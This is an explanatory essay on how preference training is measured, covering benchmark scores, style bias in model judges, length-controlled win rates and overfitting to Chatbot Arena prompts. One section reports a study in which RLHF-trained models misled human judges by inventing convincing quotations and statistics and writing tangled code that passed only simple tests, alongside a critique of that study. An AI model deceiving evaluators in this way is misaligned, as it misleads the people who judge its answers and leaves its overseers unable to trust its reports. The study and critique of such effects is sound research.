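Here λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the tuned one. For every pair, the highest score on the 21 datasets came at some λ below 1. In the 17 pairs for which a win rate on AlpacaEval 2 could also be measured, the highest-scoring model had a lower win rate than the fully tuned model, by 0.9 to 16.6 points. Someone who chose a model by its exam scores would have picked one that was worse at open-ended requests.

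Examples can also replace some of the tuning on open-ended requests. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), three examples in the prompt gave the base model Mistral-7B an average rating of 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official tuned version. However, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested the same method on more models, and most did not match their tuned versions. The base models were competitive on the first turn of a conversation but significantly worse on the second, possibly because the examples showed only single exchanges. This weakness would not affect an exam score, because an exam question has no second turn.

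Multiple-choice tests can still detect some effects of preference training. On TruthfulQA, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF model did much better. RLHF also made GPT-4's confidence less reliable, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown. On a subset of MMLU, the probabilities the base model assigned to its answers closely matched how often it was right, but the RLHF model's matched much less well.

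### The user prompts and the filters

For the user comparison, OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and from its API, the service through which developers use its models. For each prompt, it generated one answer per model and showed the pair in random order, without naming the models, to labelers who judged which answer the user would have wanted. With this many prompts, the margin of error is only about 1.2 points, assuming the prompts are independent. The choice of prompts is a larger source of uncertainty. The report does not break the result down by type of request or give the number of prompts from each service, and a footnote lists several filters but not how many prompts they removed.

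One filter removed prompts with personal information, which probably excluded many requests for help with real documents. Letters and résumés usually contain names and addresses, which requests for poems often lack. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise work on text the user supplied, though its data come from 2024 and 2025 and the share may have been different in early 2023. Chatterji and colleagues kept these requests by using software to strip personal details from messages before classifying them. A test set could keep them too by replacing personal details with invented ones.

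OpenAI also removed prompts involving sexual content, hate speech and similar material, which are some of the prompts on which safety training changes a model's behavior most. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for disallowed content. It is hard to say how including these prompts would have changed the win rate, because labelers judging what the user wanted might have preferred the answer that complied. Without them, the 70.2% win rate describes ordinary requests and provides little evidence about how users would react to more refusals.

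Short prompts such as "Hello, ChatGPT!" give a judge little to compare, so removing them probably raised the win rate of the better model. But some short messages are real requests. Chatterji and colleagues give the invented example of "10 more", sent after a user has asked for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. A filter based only on the length of the latest message would remove it. They also classified 11% of messages as expressing something without asking for information or a task. Some of these are greetings, but others may be about the user's feelings, where the tone of a reply matters a great deal.

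Removing overly common prompts makes a test set more varied but less like the service's traffic. If thousands of people send the same request, the quality of the answer affects all of them. A developer who wants to know how often users get a better answer should keep such prompts in proportion to their use, or weight them accordingly.

An invented example shows how much the filters could matter. If they removed 20% of all prompts, and labelers would have split evenly on those, GPT-4's win rate across all prompts would be 0.8 × 70.2 + 0.2 × 50 ≈ 66%. That is about four points lower, a difference more than three times the margin of error.

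### Why benchmark scores now rise after pretraining

OpenAI's conclusion that post-training barely changes capability applies to the methods it used in 2023. Many developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A program gives the model a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference, or if its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Unlike in preference training, nobody judges which of two answers is better.

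*Olmo 3* allows a comparison of the two kinds of training within one model. These are results for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version after each stage:

| Test | SFT | After DPO | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
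| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |

DPO raised the win rate by 9.5 points and left MMLU unchanged. Reinforcement learning then doubled the IFBench score and raised the mathematics score by 7 points, while the win rate fell back to its level after SFT. The reinforcement learning stage included some general chat as well as checkable tasks.

Gains this large are not guaranteed. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raised an 8-billion-parameter model's overall average only from 61.0 to 61.9. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to diagnose failed training runs, and found no detectable improvement on new tasks of the same kind. The model could already solve most of those tasks after supervised fine-tuning, and its remaining errors were usually the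 same on every attempt, so there were probably few successful attempts to reward on the rest.

Preference rewards can raise benchmark scores too. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model with the same algorithm and number of prompts. They trained one copy on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, and another on open-ended chat prompts, with a reward model scoring the replies.

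| Test | Base model | Mathematics with a checker | Chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The two kinds of training were about equally good for mathematics and coding, but the preference reward was far better for chat. Better formatting explains little of the improvement in mathematics. Among the chat-trained model's answers on MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, while correct solutions in the wrong format fell only from 1.8% to 0.8%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned to recognize correct reasoning. They started from a base model without SFT, so their experiment does not show how much the same reward would improve a model already trained to follow instructions.

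## Imitation models: when judges reward style

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built their own imitation models to check these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human judges liked the models' answers, but benchmark scores stayed flat or fell.

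Evaluators measure preference training with the same kind of judgment used in this study, so if judges reward style in imitation models, they may also reward it in models trained with RLHF or DPO. The study provides no evidence about what preference training does to a model, because the imitation models went through SFT only.

### Copying ChatGPT's answers

Gudibande and colleagues gathered ChatGPT answers that were already online. Their main dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and two LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to reproduce the answers, using up to 150 million tokens.

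About 70 crowdworkers then compared answers from the imitation models and ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This figure counts every tie as a success, so it is not a win rate. ChatGPT won the other 30%, so if ties count as half, the imitation model's win rate could be anywhere from 35% to 70%. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

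The benchmarks were MMLU, a programming test called HumanEval, and Natural Questions, which asks for short facts such as the name of an actor. Training on ShareGPT-Mix did not improve the models on any of them, and it lowered some scores. These are the results on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
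| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

With more imitation data, the crowdworkers' ratings soon leveled off, and scores on Natural Questions fell further behind the base model's. A larger base model improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

The models did learn ChatGPT's way of presenting an answer. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% after training on 150 million tokens. When ChatGPT answered the same prompt again, it used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 classified as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

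The fall on Natural Questions may overstate how much the models forgot. As with InstructGPT on DROP, the scoring favors short answers. An answer must exactly match a reference answer, so a correct name inside a full sentence scores zero. Gudibande and colleagues had asked ChatGPT to keep the answers in the third dataset to a few words, so some of the gain from 17 to 22 could come from learning the format. They also suspected that conversational training data conflicts with the benchmarks, but they did not measure how much of the fall this caused.

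### Separating the judge from the prompts

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers without expert knowledge or much time missed factual errors in confident, well-organized answers. This is plausible, but the crowdworkers also judged answers to different prompts from those in the benchmarks. If many of the 255 prompts asked for ideas or advice, a model with weak factual knowledge could have answered them about as well as ChatGPT. The researchers also removed coding prompts because crowdworkers could not check the answers reliably. That was sensible, but it meant that weak programming could not affect the ratings. Experts could have settled the question by checking the same 255 pairs of answers for correctness.

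Another way to separate the two explanations is to change only the prompts or only the answers. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tried each with Arena-Hard in *Style Outweighs Substance*. When they replaced its technical queries with questions from Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking of the models hardly changed. The judge's instructions and the choice of opponent affected the ranking more. This suggests that the judge applied much the same standards to very different prompts. However, the measured gain from training one model could still change even if the ranking stayed the same.

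For the second experiment, the researchers kept the prompts and altered the highest-scoring model's answers. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers in several styles, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claims. The researchers created wrong answers themselves by changing one important fact in each answer, for instance by replacing "always" with "never". GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers.

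| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge penalized a bad tone far more heavily than a false statement. The gap between 13% and 96% is only a rough measure of how it weighs tone against accuracy, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error affected only one fact. A stronger judge might also have detected more of the errors. Even so, if a serious mistake in every answer lowers the score by only 13%, a modest improvement in accuracy will barely raise it.

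Feuer and colleagues also asked four model judges to rate answers overall and on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models they tested, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. They took this as a sign that judges implicitly give style the most weight, but a judge could also form an overall impression first and then choose a style score to match. The experiment with altered answers is stronger evidence because the researchers knew exactly what had changed.

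### Judge scores and ground truth after DPO

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench (short for "Substance Outweighs Style") to measure some of what judges neglect. It combines 19 existing benchmarks and 152,380 test items with known correct answers, and it reports separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to test versions of Llama 3 8B trained with SFT on three different datasets, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs.

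| SFT dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO raised every model's Arena-Hard score and lowered every model's world knowledge score. The changes in instruction following are too small to interpret, because each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved substantially only for the Magpie model, whose Arena-Hard score also more than doubled, so in that case the judge's preference coincided with one real improvement.

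Feuer and colleagues found that larger SFT datasets improved all three SOS-Bench scores, especially instruction following, and that the gains from DPO were much smaller. In the table, models trained on different SFT data differed by up to 7.2 points on instruction following and 6.7 on safety before DPO, while DPO changed those scores by at most 2 and 5 points, respectively. Arena-Hard ranked the three SFT models in the opposite order to their instruction following and safety scores, so someone choosing by Arena-Hard alone would have picked Magpie, the worst on both.

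These results don't establish a general limit on preference training. Feuer and colleagues used small models and one preference dataset, and some alternatives to DPO did better in the same experiment, though none improved every score. The *Olmo 3* team's preference pairs raised scores in mathematics and coding. SOS-Bench and Arena-Hard also differ in their prompts, not only their scoring, so comparing them cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the judge.

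### Approval and correctness on the same questions

The most direct test is to ask people whether an answer is correct and compare their judgment with the answer key. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this before and after training, using the same 250 questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and the same 250 programming problems from the APPS dataset.

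For each QuALITY question, the model had to choose one of two possible answers and argue for it. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. The judges earned more when they were right. They did not know which model had produced an answer, and no judge saw the same question twice.

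Wen and colleagues started with 7-billion-parameter models that had gone through SFT, then trained them further with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They tried two reward models on QuALITY, one trained on people's evaluations of answers to this kind of question and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

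In all three experiments, the judges approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
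| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On two-choice questions in the first experiment, the judges were wrong more than half the time after the model was trained, which is worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes for both models' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs in the programming problems.

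The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. Before training, a model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Some of the programming model's faulty programs passed every test a student wrote, and their tangled structure made the mistakes hard to find by reading the code.

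Wen and colleagues tested approval and correctness on the same prompts and still found this gap, so an evaluator could not close it that way. Easier questions might narrow it, since judges could check more of the answers. But the evaluator would then learn little about harder questions, where users also have trouble spotting mistakes.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported that major bugs in the training half of the study made the training unrealistic and especially likely to produce models that exploit the reward. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. The numbers in the table are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does.

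The study still provides some evidence about judges, because people with relevant experience and a financial incentive approved many wrong answers, whatever caused the models to write them. Evaluators who rely on human approval face that risk with any model that writes persuasively. Researchers would need to repeat the human evaluation with models that had undergone proper RLHF training to find out how large the effect is in those models.

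### Style as part of what users want

One reply to these studies is that style is part of an answer's quality. A person who asks for help with a difficult letter may care about tone as much as content, and clear headings make a long explanation easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that visual signals such as headings and emphasis helped people remember and apply what they had learned. Those studies tested teaching materials, so they don't show that more bold type improves a chatbot's answer, but they give readers a good reason to prefer visible structure. Copying ChatGPT's style also led the imitation models to produce less toxic text than LLaMA.

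This reply works for a win rate, which should include everything users value, but not for the QuALITY and APPS experiments. Wen and colleagues asked those judges only about correctness, and a persuasive argument for the wrong option didn't help anyone.

How much style matters also depends on the request. In an exploratory breakdown of the French arena votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that heavier use of bold type went with 39% higher odds of winning when users asked for advice and 35% higher odds when they asked for a summary, but had no clear association with winning for translation. After they accounted for length and language, heavier bolding went with about 16% higher odds in conversations with one user message and 3% higher odds in longer ones. The extra messages may not be the cause of this difference, because users decide whether to continue a conversation. Still, a test set of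 only single messages could give formatting more influence than it has in longer conversations.

Users' preferences about tone vary in a similar way. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. The analysts suggested that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them as a joke. A rule that always penalized negativity would misjudge those answers.

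### How length control works

Evaluators can also keep the judge and adjust the win rate for style. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which adjusts for answer length. They showed why this was needed by asking GPT-4 Turbo for different amounts of detail. Against its own ordinary answers, the model won 64.3% of comparisons when asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

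Their correction estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. They first fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(M + L + D))

M is the general difference between the two models, L is the effect of the difference in length between their answers, and D is how much the particular prompt favors one model or the other. L levels off as the length difference grows, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from another paragraph. Only L is then set to zero, and the predicted probabilities are averaged over all 805 prompts.

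Suppose that on a typical prompt, M is 0.2, L is 0.6 and D is 0. With these invented values, the model has a 69% chance of winning. Without the length term, L, its chance is 55%, so most of its apparent advantage came with the extra length.

After the correction, asking for more detail had much less effect on the score. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the rankings, which suggests that some of them had gained from writing longer answers. One model trained with DPO dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%, while a version of GPT-4 that wrote much shorter answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

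Length control also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, a good result for a test meant to predict what Arena users prefer. The higher correlation does not show that the test measures accuracy better, because those users can also miss errors and favor certain styles.

### What the corrections leave in

Length control does not make a judge better at finding mistakes. Feuer and colleagues could make an answer wrong by changing a word or two, which barely changed its length. If the judge overlooked the error, adjusting for length would not have helped. Lists, tone and a model judge's preference for its own writing can also still affect the result. Dubois and colleagues note that evaluators could add further terms to the regression for such biases, but they would have to know what to measure.

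The length adjustment is imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a Llama 3 model trained with DPO to obey instructions about length. Changing the requested length could move the model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. Some of that movement may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

For the same reason, the correction can remove real quality. If a model writes more on the prompts where it has more to contribute, the regression may attribute its wins to length. Dubois and colleagues produced an extreme version of this problem by cutting GPT-4's weaker answers down to a few characters. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, giving a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, compared with 3.7% unadjusted. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced the 25.9% to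 12.2%, still far above the unadjusted rate.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to human votes on Chatbot Arena. It adjusted for length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that voters might sometimes have preferred longer answers because they were better, for example when a longer answer to a reasoning question showed the steps.

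According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena's leaderboard has shown this adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. But in August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on web searches differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it used the unadjusted ranking for search while it studied the difference (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). An evaluator who changes the mix of prompts may therefore need to re-estimate the style effects.

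Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together. In their data, adjusting for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Reporting both results would also be useful for measuring preference training. If a model's win rate against its SFT version were 65% before adjustment and 55% after it, readers would know that ten points of the gain were associated with longer or more heavily formatted answers.

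## Chatbot Arena: training on the users who supply the test

Developers can raise a model's win rate by training it on the kinds of prompts that the test uses. Chatbot Arena makes this possible by sending its users' prompts to the companies whose models answer them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model could gain from this data. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that had entered its own models on the site.

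### How Chatbot Arena works

A visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt and sees answers from two models, labeled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote, so visitors cannot judge a model by its reputation.

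The research organization LMSYS ran the site at first. The operator later used the name LMArena and is now a company called Arena. In 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. So at most 12% of the conversations led to a vote, partly because users can also chat with a single model.

Arena converts the votes into scores with a rescaled version of the formula that reward models use:

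P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((score of A − score of B) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning, leaving ties aside. The formula accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, but it assigns each model a single skill level for all prompts. Close rankings can also depend on very few votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed which model ranked first in a set of 57,477 votes by removing five votes chosen for that purpose.

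An Arena score describes how well a model does with the site's users and the prompts they write. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* (November 2025), about 28% of prompts concern software, 25% writing and language, and 17% science, with some overlap between categories. Singh and colleagues noted that the site's limit of 12,000 characters per prompt rules out some long or complex requests. They also cited a sample of 33,000 prompts with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

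### How Arena-Hard selects its prompts

Arena-Hard is a cheaper test that uses prompts from Chatbot Arena but has a language model judge the responses. Arena's researchers built it from 200,000 user prompts, which they first used software to sort into more than 4,000 topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven criteria it met, such as being specific, requiring specialist knowledge and involving problem-solving. The researchers kept 250 topics with an average score of at least 6 and picked two prompts at random from each, for a total of 500.

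In the original version, the judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4 model. It makes each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and can rate a win as slight or large. The test covers only single exchanges.

Selecting prompts this way changes how much each topic counts in the test. Every chosen topic supplies two prompts, however many users asked about it, and most of the selected prompts are technical problems. The criteria also favor prompts that show large differences between models. GPT-4 beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often on prompts that met more of the criteria. Arena-Hard is therefore good at detecting which of two models is stronger, but the size of a win on it may overstate the difference an average Arena user would notice.

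### The experiment with Arena data

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere on three mixes of data, which differed only in their proportions. Some examples came from Arena battles, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covered instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages. Each run lasted 1,300 steps with a batch size of 128, or about 166,000 examples.

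The researchers then compared each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the three models on MMLU.

| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

With 70% Arena data, the win rate rose by 26.4 points, enough to match Llama. Most of the gain came from the first 30%. The remaining 7.2 points are less certain, because with 500 prompts the margin of error for the difference between two such win rates is about six points.

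The paper's headline figure is a relative gain of 112%, from a win rate of 23.5% to 49.9%. That percentage depends heavily on the opponent. Against a weaker model that the 0% version already beat 60% of the time, the same improvement in skill would have raised the win rate to about 83% under the formula for Arena scores, a relative gain of only 38%. The change in points also depends on the opponent, but readers can at least see the starting win rate.

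All three models went through SFT only, so the experiment does not measure the effect of preference training. A developer could also take prompts for RLHF or DPO from Arena, but the gain might be larger or smaller than with SFT.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, because each SFT example includes an answer, so changing the mix changed the answers too. If the Arena examples had better answers, or answers in a style that GPT-4o rates highly, the win rate could have risen even if the two sources had similar prompts. Style may have helped Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models in the same way. To separate the two causes, a researcher could have one strong model write new answers to the prompts from both sources and then repeat the training.

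### Were the gains specific to Arena?

Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains from Arena data were "highly specific" and did not carry over to other tasks. They based this conclusion on only one test outside Arena, MMLU, and its results are hard to interpret.

The scores do not fall steadily as the share of Arena data grows. The 30% model scored 2.1 points below the model with no Arena data, but the 70% model scored only 0.6 points below it. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which gives a margin of error of roughly 1.1 points for each difference. The choice of questions therefore cannot explain the 2.1-point drop, but chance in training could, because each mix was trained only once. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues describe the three scores as "very similar", which fits the evidence better than the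 claim of a decline in their main text.

If the drop is real, Arena data may not have caused it directly. The total amount of training was fixed, so the 70% model was trained on less than a third as much of Cohere's other data as the 0% model. Adding Arena data without removing other data would test whether the Arena data itself does any harm.

MMLU is also a poor test of whether fine-tuning has made a model better in general. It mainly measures knowledge from pretraining, which a short round of fine-tuning may be unable to improve. DPO improved Olmo 3's coding and mathematics, for example, but left its MMLU score almost unchanged.

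A few more tests would have made the result much easier to interpret:

| Additional test | What a clear gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| Prompts from another chat log, with the same judge and opponent | The training also helps with other people's requests |
| LiveCodeBench and MATH | The model solves more technical problems correctly |
| IFEval | The model follows explicit instructions more closely |
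| Arena-Hard with an adjustment for length and formatting | The judge preferred more than the presentation |

Prompts from another chat log, such as WildChat, would be the most useful addition because they would change the users but not the scoring. If the win rate on WildChat also rose by about 26 points, the model would have become better at answering chat requests in general. If it stayed flat, the case that the model had overfitted to Arena would be much stronger.

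A gain limited to Arena would still be an improvement for a company whose users resemble Arena's, just as OpenAI benefited from training InstructGPT on its own customers' requests. The gain becomes misleading when a developer presents it as evidence about a different population, such as hospital staff or people who write mostly in Hindi.

### How the prompts change over time

Chatbot Arena should be harder to overfit than a fixed test because users can ask anything they like. Singh and colleagues checked whether the prompts keep changing and found both long-term shifts and many repeats.

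English prompts fell from over 80% of the total to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025, according to their chart of monthly shares. Their figures for the first and last months show a smaller drop, from about 76% to 57%. Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025. The shares of mathematics, coding and longer conversations also grew.

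Such shifts can change a ranking even when the models stay the same. Singh and colleagues showed this in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat Model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. Early battles mostly used the first task, and later ones mostly used the second. When the researchers retired D halfway through, it ranked lower than if it had stayed, because it missed most of the prompts it was good at.

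A shift in what users ask could also distort a measurement of preference training. If a developer enters the SFT model in autumn and the DPO model the following spring, the difference in their scores includes the effect of any such shift. Testing both models over the same weeks avoids this.

Arena's own decisions also affect the mix of prompts. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started counting those votes. Arena reported that these battles include earlier conversation as context and tend to have longer, harder prompts, with more coding and instruction following. Voters also tended to favor the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrects the scores for both tendencies.

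### How often the prompts repeat

Singh and colleagues counted repeated prompts in 197,217 single-turn conversations that Chatbot Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.1% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word. Including very similar prompts raised this to 9%. Singh and colleagues argued that a company with a large sample of one month's prompts would have an advantage the next month.

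Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* is more reassuring. It analyzed 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day. Many of the repeats were greetings, which made up 2.1% of the data, or popular trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". The trick questions became more common when a company released a new model.

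The two analyses measured different things:

| | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those sent to Cohere's models | Those from the site's battles |
| Definition of a repeat | Identical text, or similarity above 0.95 | Similarity of at least 0.7 |
| Comparison | Within a month, or between two months | With all earlier days in the data |
| Repeats on the same day | Count toward the 20.1% | Do not count toward the 25% |

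Similarity here means how close two prompts are when a language model represents each one's meaning as a list of numbers. The two teams used different models for this, so their thresholds are not on exactly the same scale. Arena chose 0.7 by reading examples and deciding when two prompts meant the same thing, so its rule catches reworded questions that an exact match would miss.

Many same-day repeats come from one person sending the same prompt to several pairs of models, so the share of new prompts fell when Arena included the same day in its comparison. Arena's article gives 65% both as the share of prompts that had appeared before and as the share that was unique, but only the second fits its other figures. If 35% of prompts were repeats and 60% of those came from the same user, removing those same-user repeats would leave about 82% unique, close to the 80% that Arena reports.

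Cohere's data may also contain extra duplicates, because the company would have received the same prompt twice if two of its models were paired in a battle. This could have contributed to the March peak, when Cohere was testing several versions of its models at once. But Cohere saw only part of the site's traffic, so it would have missed repeats that went to other companies. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data.

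So the two sets of results are compatible. Arena's figures even imply more repetition over the long term, since about a quarter of a day's prompts resemble something from an earlier day. Suppose two models each win 50% of the time on new prompts, but one has learned good answers to old questions and wins 70% of the time on those. If a quarter of the prompts are repeats, that model wins 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 50 = 55% overall, a lead of about 35 Arena points.

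Repeats are unlikely to explain most of the gain in the training experiment, however. If a quarter of the Arena-Hard prompts had close matches in the training data, and the 70% model won on all of them, its win rate would have risen by at most 19 points with nothing else changed. It actually rose by 26.4. Arena-Hard also leaves out greetings and other simple prompts that people often repeat. The model probably learned something about answering prompts like those in Arena-Hard, or about the style the judge preferred. Scoring the prompts with close matches separately would directly test whether repeats explain the gain.

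Arena also found that fewer than 1% of its users' prompts appear in popular benchmarks, so training a model on benchmark questions gives it little advantage on Chatbot Arena. The figure doesn't measure the advantage a model could get from training on Chatbot Arena's own prompts.

In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filter for duplicates. The filter keeps a limited number of copies of each of the most frequent prompts and discards the extra copies, which removes about 10% of votes. Because it matches only identical text, a reworded strawberry question can still get through.

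### Arena's reply and the rules since

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the 112% gain is not evidence about Chatbot Arena, because it came from a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, with no human votes.

They were right that the experiment did not measure a gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues relied on a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, but a correlation across many models does not guarantee that the two tests will give similar results for one model trained on Arena data. If the training taught the model to write answers that GPT-4o in particular rates highly, human voters might see less improvement. Entering the three models on Chatbot Arena would have shown whether the gain carried over to the live site.

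Still, Arena's researchers had promoted Arena-Hard as a way to predict the site's human rankings, so the result gives some reason to expect a gain in those rankings too. Arena has also adopted automatic judging itself. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), it introduced AutoEvals in July 2026, which ranks models using reward models based on its users' votes.

The operators also defended the use of their data, writing in a statement quoted by the news site The Decoder that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" was "a positive thing". This fairly describes the purpose of preference training. But developers also use the leaderboard as evidence of general ability, and a model tuned to Arena's users could rank higher there than its performance elsewhere justifies.

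A dispute of this kind arose in 2025, when Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena that it had customized for human preference. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Arena added the publicly available version to the site and promised to update its policies.

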